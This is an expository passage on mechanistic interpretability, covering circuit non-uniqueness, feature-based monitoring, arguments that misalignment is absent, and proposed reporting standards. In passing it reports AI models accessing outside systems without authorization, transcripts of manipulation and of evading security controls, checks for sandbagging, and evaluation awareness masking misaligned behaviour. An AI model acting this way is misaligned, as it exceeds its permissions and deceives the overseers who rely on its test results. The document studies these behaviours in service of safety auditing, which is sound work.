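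Later work has found cases where localization helps. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compared editing components chosen by their effect on the output with editing components that appeared to look facts up. The lookup edits held up better when the question or answer format changed, and they left the model less able to relearn the deleted information. This fits the Paris example, where adding points to Rome leaves the old fact in place, so another wording might bring it back. Changing the lookup leaves fewer ways to recover that fact. The benefit isn't universal, as *Navigating by Old Maps* found in Mistral 7B.

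The 2023 result is therefore best read as a warning about one kind of localization and one kind of edit. An engineer can choose an edit without finding a unique circuit, because two locations that give the same lasting change with equally few side effects are equally useful. But the engineer still has to test the edit on new wordings and unrelated tasks. Removing knowledge is more demanding than overriding an answer, because the model's old route to the answer must also stop working.

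### Choosing what to monitor

Monitoring also doesn't require a unique answer. If two features in different layers predict the same behavior equally well, an auditor can use either without deciding which is the true location. Even a feature that plays no part in producing the behavior can be a useful warning sign, as long as it stays correlated with the behavior.

While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used features to find leads for investigators to check, which is a modest and sensible use. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an automated process selected transcripts in which a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile. The selected transcripts included episodes of strategic manipulation and of getting around security controls, as well as rule-breaking accompanied by features associated with guilt.

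Exceeding a percentile cutoff doesn't by itself indicate danger. If Anthropic calculated the cutoffs over the transcripts being screened, each feature would flag 1% of them even if nothing was wrong. With 20 unrelated features, about 18% of transcripts would exceed at least one cutoff. The monitor is useful only if flagged transcripts contain real problems more often than the others do, so an auditor has to read some of both.

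Instability is a bigger problem here than non-uniqueness. If a developer retrains the autoencoder or the model, the feature may disappear or respond differently, so the auditor has to validate the monitor again. But this is a practical problem, and the auditor can measure the monitor's performance by counting detections and false alarms on labeled examples.

### Why a claim of absence needs every route

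To disable a behavior, an auditor usually has to break every circuit that is sufficient for it. In the two-head model where either head is enough, removing A alone leaves the behavior intact. Disabling the behavior is easier when all the circuits share a component, but an auditor who has found only one circuit can't tell whether they do.

Even a good search can miss some of the routes by which a model produces a behavior. If a behavior has ten independent routes and a method has a 95% chance of finding each one, the chance that it finds all ten is only about 60%. In a real model, an auditor can't calculate this risk because nobody knows how many routes there are or how likely the method is to find each one.

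The search is harder still when the behavior has never occurred. Activation patching needs a prompt that produces the behavior. An auditor trying to show that a model contains no mechanism for long-term deception, for example, may not have one. The auditor then has to guess what the mechanism would look like or plant an artificial one, and a method that finds the planted mechanism may not find a real one.

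In principle, an auditor could avoid listing the routes by monitoring a place that all of them cross. In a transformer, that place is the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer reads from and adds to, because everything the early layers contribute to later ones passes through it. But a monitor that reads the entire stream still has to detect the dangerous signal in every form it might take, which is difficult.

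Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, contains an explicit argument from absence. It claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, and supports this with four narrower claims:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training processes used for these models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
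- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

These claims rest on the models' history, training and test results, not on having found all the components that could produce misalignment and shown them to be harmless. That is reasonable given the state of circuit discovery, but the claims can share a weakness. If Anthropic judged its earlier models with similar tests, a blind spot in those tests would weaken both the first claim and the last. Anthropic lists among the limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

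Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no new experiments on the models' activations or weights. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Their agreement that the risk was low is therefore not evidence that anyone has located and excluded the dangerous mechanisms.

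Behavioral evidence led Anthropic to raise its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the Mythos 5.1 card. Anthropic cited uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

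The search for these incidents is a useful comparison for searches inside a network. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic could fix the gap in coverage by widening the search because transcripts can be counted and listed, but there is no comparable list of the routes through a large language model.

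Researchers can also quantify part of the uncertainty in behavioral tests. To look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, Anthropic reviewed 500 random transcripts from automated chemical and biological evaluations of Mythos 5.1 and 300 from cybersecurity evaluations. A grader model gave none of them more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If the grader would have recognized every case, the sandbagging rate is below about 0.6% in the chemical and biological evaluations and below about 1% in the cybersecurity evaluations, each with 95% confidence. These bounds don't account for cases the grader can't recognize or apply to situations unlike the evaluations. An internal search has the same two limitations, and so far there is no agreed way to calculate a comparable bound for it.

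Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using mechanistic interpretability for safety. A partial circuit is most likely to cause false confidence when an analyst concludes that something is absent from the model because it isn't in the circuit, since the analyst can mistake the part they understand for the whole mechanism. The same circuit could still be good evidence that its components contribute to the behavior.

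Anthropic's final judgments also involve more discretion than a formal argument might suggest. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card that followed in November, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that misalignment risk remained low, but described the marginal decisions about risk categories as ultimately "a function of vibes", made after the company had gathered a large amount of data. That card also has a section on model internals. To treat such a section as strong evidence that a mechanism is absent, an auditor would need an estimate of how often the same methods miss a mechanism that is known to be there.

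## What a localization claim should report

If a paper reports only that two heads cause a behavior, readers don't know how the analyst ablated the other heads, whether a second search would find the same two, or whether another pair would do just as well. Several research groups have proposed what analysts should report to answer these questions. Their proposals cover sampling error and the choice of settings fairly well, but none requires a thorough search for rival circuits.

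*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* provided an early baseline for judging a circuit's scores in 2024. Its test for unnecessary connections adds random paths to the circuit, then compares the effect of removing a connection with the effect of removing one of the added paths. The published circuit for indirect object identification failed this test, and removing about 20% of its connections hardly changed its faithfulness. For the greater-than task, the figure was about 50%. Another test checks whether the rest of the model still has information about the task after the circuit is removed. This can reveal that a backup exists, but not which components it consists of.

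### The ladder of claims

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask authors to state the estimand, the class of interventions that the claim covers, and the equivalence class of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. The estimand is the exact quantity being measured, such as the average change in logit difference when a head is ablated.

They also sort claims using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests:

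- **Association:** activations at one layer predict whether the model will refuse. This shows that an analyst can read refusal from that layer, but not that the layer produces it.
- **Intervention:** changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. This shows that the change works on the tested prompts, but not that the analyst has found *the* refusal mechanism.
- **Counterfactual:** on one prompt where the model wrongly complied, a particular change to its activations would have made it refuse. This says nothing about other prompts.

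Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher rung. Even evidence from the right rung can be consistent with several answers, so Joshi and colleagues treat "a circuit exists" and "this is the only circuit" as separate claims.

Counterfactual claims about a named head in a network seem easier to verify than counterfactual claims in general, which have been described as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. An analyst can run the same prompt again with the head ablated, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug. The analyst only has to specify whether later components are allowed to change in response, since direct and total effects can differ. Counterfactuals about concepts, such as "if the model had considered the request harmless", are much harder to verify because nobody knows exactly which activations to change.

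### Counting claims that go too far

Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 annotate 50 interpretability papers, under human oversight, to estimate how often papers overstate their evidence. It extracted 186 claims and placed the method and wording of each on the ladder. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% used wording from a higher rung than the method supports. A typical example is a paper that describes an activation patching experiment as finding "the circuit". Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate of overstatement, at 64%.

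The count measures how a reader could interpret the wording, not whether the findings are wrong. It ignores hedges, so "may encode" counts the same as "encodes", and it counts "the circuit" as a claim of uniqueness even when it is only a name. Reclassifying the most conventional phrases as harmless lowers the rate to 47.0%.

Joshi and colleagues call 47% to 54% the robust range, but rerunning the same Claude model with a single fixed prompt gave only 41.9%. When seven language models classified the same claims, their agreement about the wording fell short of the standard the team had set in advance. The paper's count also places "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, while its checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. The rate therefore depends heavily on how one reads a few common verbs.

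The checklist is short and useful. Authors state what they measured, which rung their method reaches, which rung their claim needs, and whether the two match. They then list the alternatives they haven't ruled out, the settings they varied, and the models and tasks to which the claim applies. The paper also warns that evidence that a group of directions matters doesn't establish what each direction means, since many bases describe the same group. The checklist's weakness is that an author can write "other circuits may achieve the same effect" without looking for any.

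### Rerunning the search

Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating discovery on at least 100 bootstrap samples, then reporting the average Jaccard index between the circuits and how much the circuits' error varies. If the average index is no higher than a tentative threshold of 0.8, researchers should warn readers that the circuit may not be stable. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share about 89% of their connections. Of the eight combinations of task and model compared earlier, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small exceeds this threshold.

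A circuit can also pass this test for uninteresting reasons. If each search kept a random 90% of a network's connections, the average index would be about 0.82, so the index means little unless the circuit's size is also reported. Even a perfect index doesn't rule out a rival circuit, as the two-head model showed when ties were broken alphabetically.

The same 100 runs also give the share of runs that kept each component, which would reveal any stable core that the average index doesn't show.

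Méloux and colleagues also recommend varying the intervention. In one experiment on GPT-2 small, they made the contrasting input by adding random noise to the original and tried nine noise levels. The circuits changed with the noise level, and their overlap was most erratic around 0.2. An analyst who tried only one level would not know whether the circuit depended on that choice.

### Error bounds that survive repeated checking

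A candidate circuit's score is an estimate from a limited number of tests. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows how to bound the error in that estimate, even if the analyst keeps checking the results and choosing new tests.

The method starts by fixing the target, which is the average of a score between 0 and 1 over a stated distribution of prompts and interventions. If the analyst decides on $n$ tests in advance, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimate is within

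$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true average. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.043. It isn't valid for an analyst who checks the score after every batch and stops when it looks good, because each check is another chance to be misled by luck.

One fix is to divide the 5% risk among all possible stopping points. Asiaee gives the $n$th check a share of $6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$, so the shares add up to at most $\delta$ however long the analyst continues. This widens the margin at 1,000 tests to 0.095.

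A sharper method imagines a gambler who bets against each possible value $m$ of the true average. The gambler starts with 1 dollar, and after $n$ tests has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t(B_t - m)\big)$$

where $B_t$ is the score on test $t$ and $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, chosen before that test. If $m$ is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. The analyst can therefore rule out any value of $m$ against which the gambler has reached 20 dollars, no matter when that happens.

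Suppose every test gives a perfect score and the gambler bets 0.5 against an average of 0.9. Each test multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05, so the total passes 20 dollars after 62 tests. Asiaee compared an image classifier with an unpruned copy of itself, for which every score is perfect. Certifying an average of at least 0.9 took 64 tests by betting and 889 by dividing the risk.

An analyst may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to break the circuit. Counted equally, these tests would make the circuit look worse than it is on the stated distribution, so each one gets a smaller weight. Suppose an intervention makes up 1% of draws from the target distribution and 50% of draws from the analyst's list of suspects, and the analyst draws from the list 30% of the time and from the target distribution otherwise. The intervention then appears in 15.7% of tests, and each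 of these counts for 0.01/0.157, or about a sixteenth of an ordinary test. This weighting keeps the search for failures from biasing the average, but the search didn't save time in a comparison over five random seeds. A search that learned from past failures needed a median of 3,800 tests to certify a good score, against 1,217 for ordinary random sampling, and was no faster at exposing a poor one.

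Searching among circuits needs a separate correction, because the best of many candidates will look good partly by luck. The simplest correction divides the 5% risk by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, the gambler has to reach 2,000 dollars instead of 20, which takes 156 perfect scores instead of 62. The increase is modest, but the analyst has to count every candidate, including the discarded ones.

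These bounds account for sampling error in the score, and stating the target makes clear that the score depends on the intervention. One image classifier pruned to half the units in a layer had a fidelity of 99% when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 69% when the chance was 50%. The bounds do not help choose between circuits. Asiaee tested indirect-object circuits of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads in GPT-2 small and certified all five, within 118 tests, as recovering at least 90% of the behavior. Asiaee acknowledges that the method addresses estimation and not identification.

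### Grades and continuous review

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) argues that peer review at publication isn't enough. It cites two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that they couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed.

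Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can add replications, failed attempts and criticisms to a claim at any time. Each claim would link to the experiments and assumptions behind it, so if someone refuted an assumption, the platform could warn everyone who relied on the claim. They haven't yet tested whether enough researchers would take part.

They also sketch software that would estimate how close a circuit is to minimal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and convert the result to a grade from A to E. The grade is easy to read, but {A} and {B} in the two-head model would both get the top grade, so readers couldn't tell from it that another circuit does equally well.

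Their ten-item scorecard for minimal circuits is more helpful. A language model checks whether a written explanation includes evidence for each item, but a person still has to judge whether the evidence is sound. A toy explanation of an indirect-object circuit passed eight items but failed the two that require reporting results from several random seeds and exploring ties during pruning. Exploring ties is the closest any of these proposals comes to requiring a search for rivals.

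Suppose a study claims to have found the components that a model uses to mark descriptions of heart attacks as urgent. It measures success by the probability of the word "urgent". Auditors use the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead, and find that several of the components have little effect or the opposite effect. The two measures can give different results because the probability of "urgent" also depends on how likely other words are. If "urgent" and "non-urgent" both rise from 40% to 50% while every other word falls to zero, the probability of "urgent" increases but the model's preference between the two doesn't change.

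The table compares what each proposal does about four sources of ambiguity.

| Proposal | Sampling | Settings | Rival circuits | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 hypothesis tests | statistical tests | not covered | can reveal a backup but not identify it | not covered |
| Checklist with estimand and equivalence class | described in words | described in words | listed, with no search required | discussed as a source of ambiguity |
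| 100 bootstrap runs | measured for the circuit | varied and reported | may show up as instability | not covered |
| Certified error bounds | bounded for the score | intervention stated exactly | not covered | not covered |
| Grades and continuous review | checks for several seeds | compares metrics and ablations | checks for ties | advises retraining autoencoders |

An analyst could combine all five and still publish one of two equally good circuits without knowing about the other.

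### Whether it is enough that an explanation works

Some researchers would say this doesn't matter. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen so that success would be evidence of progress toward a safety goal. On this view, an explanation only has to help someone predict or control the model.

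Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to find a circuit for evaluation awareness, so it didn't matter whether such a circuit would be unique.

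Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders, judging progress by how accurately a few features could reconstruct a model's activations. In hindsight, they think they learned much more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on a few features would hold up better on new kinds of data, but this was mostly false.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. Control can fail this way, as in the hand-built XOR network, where deleting one circuit left the competing circuit working.

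They also go further than the evidence when they interpret the classifiers' failure on new data as a failure of identification, because a feature can be uniquely determined and still stop predicting the right answer when the data change. An analyst therefore has to test generalization separately.

Lan and colleagues add that someone has to define what "works" means, and test again if a benchmark proves unrepresentative. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the pragmatic approach, raises the related worry that the more researchers optimize for a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the goal it stands for (Goodhart's law).

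The pragmatic position is strongest when a claim covers only the use that was tested. The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is good evidence that the 0% rate was misleading, whether or not another direction would also have worked. It is weaker evidence that the true rate is 8%, because the steering only partly removed the problem and another direction might have given a different rate. Joshi and colleagues also accept that the degree of uniqueness needed depends on the use. In their scheme, steering requires identifying only the group of directions that carries a concept, while editing a piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual directions.

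### A claim about two heads, rewritten

The following example is illustrative, and all its results are invented. An analyst studies indirect object identification in a model with 12 layers of 12 heads and writes, "These two heads cause the behavior." The heads are 8.3 and 9.6, where the first number is the layer. A fuller report would contain the following:

| What to report | Illustrative entry |
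|---|---|
| Behavior and inputs | Preferring the right name to the wrong one, on 1,000 prompts from ten templates |
| Level of detail | Whole attention heads, with every MLP block left intact |
| Ablation | Each ablated head gets its output from a prompt with three unrelated names |
| Pass mark | The circuit keeps at least 80% of the full model's logit difference |
| Reruns that kept each head | Of 100 bootstrap runs, 100 kept 8.3, 62 kept 9.6 and 38 kept 9.9 |
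| Rival circuits | Of all 10,296 pairs of heads, three pass: 8.3 with 9.6, with 9.9 or with 10.1. No single head passes. The analyst did not search larger circuits |
| Shared by all circuits found | Head 8.3 |
| Interventions not used in discovery | On 1,000 prompts from two new templates, the analyst swapped in outputs from prompts with the opposite answer. The model switched to that answer 91% of the time for 8.3, 12% for 9.6, and 88% for 9.6, 9.9 and 10.1 together |
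| Known failure | With zeros as the replacement, 8.3 and 9.6 keep only 35% of the logit difference |

The original sentence can then become "On these prompts, with the MLP blocks intact and the other heads' outputs taken from unrelated prompts, head 8.3 together with any one of heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.1 is enough to keep at least 80% of the model's preference for the right name. No other pair of heads is enough."

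This version is longer, but it prevents a mistake that a reader of the original would probably make. To disable the behavior, the reader might ablate head 9.6, which the swaps suggest would do little. Head 8.3 is a better target, but the reader would still need to ablate it in the full model to check, because there might be a larger circuit without head 8.3, which the search of pairs couldn't have found.

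The average Jaccard index across the 100 runs is 0.68, so the circuit falls short of the proposed threshold of 0.8. As the table shows, every run found head 8.3, and the average is low only because the runs differed in which of two interchangeable heads they returned with it. Reporting "any one of three" is like reporting only the total effect of two heads when the readings can't determine each head's share.

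The reruns also never returned head 10.1, although it works as well as the other two heads. The kind of vote used to certify components might even have ruled it out. The analyst found it only by testing every pair.

The percentages in the row on new interventions need error margins. If the analyst chose the 1,000 prompts in advance, each figure is within about 4 points of the true rate with 95% confidence. The swaps matter because they test a prediction the search didn't use. If any one of the three later heads is enough to produce the answer, changing one should rarely change the answer, but changing all three usually should.

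The entry on level of detail limits the claim to whole heads. An analysis of learned features might find that only a small part of head 8.3's output matters, or that the three later heads write the same feature, without contradicting the report. If the description had to support a regulatory filing, the analyst could also add the share of defensible settings that lead to the same statement, as Mahale's filing criterion requires.

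Testing every pair is practical in a model this small. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, which give about 9 trillion possible circuits of five heads, so the analyst would have to test a sample, or exclude the heads already found and search again, as Chen and colleagues did with connections. The entry on rivals should then state how many searches the analyst ran and how they worked, since "no rivals found" means little after a single attempt. The analyst could also train a copy of the model in which another head can do the same job, and report how often the search finds it, because a search that misses this planted rival is poor evidence that no others exist.
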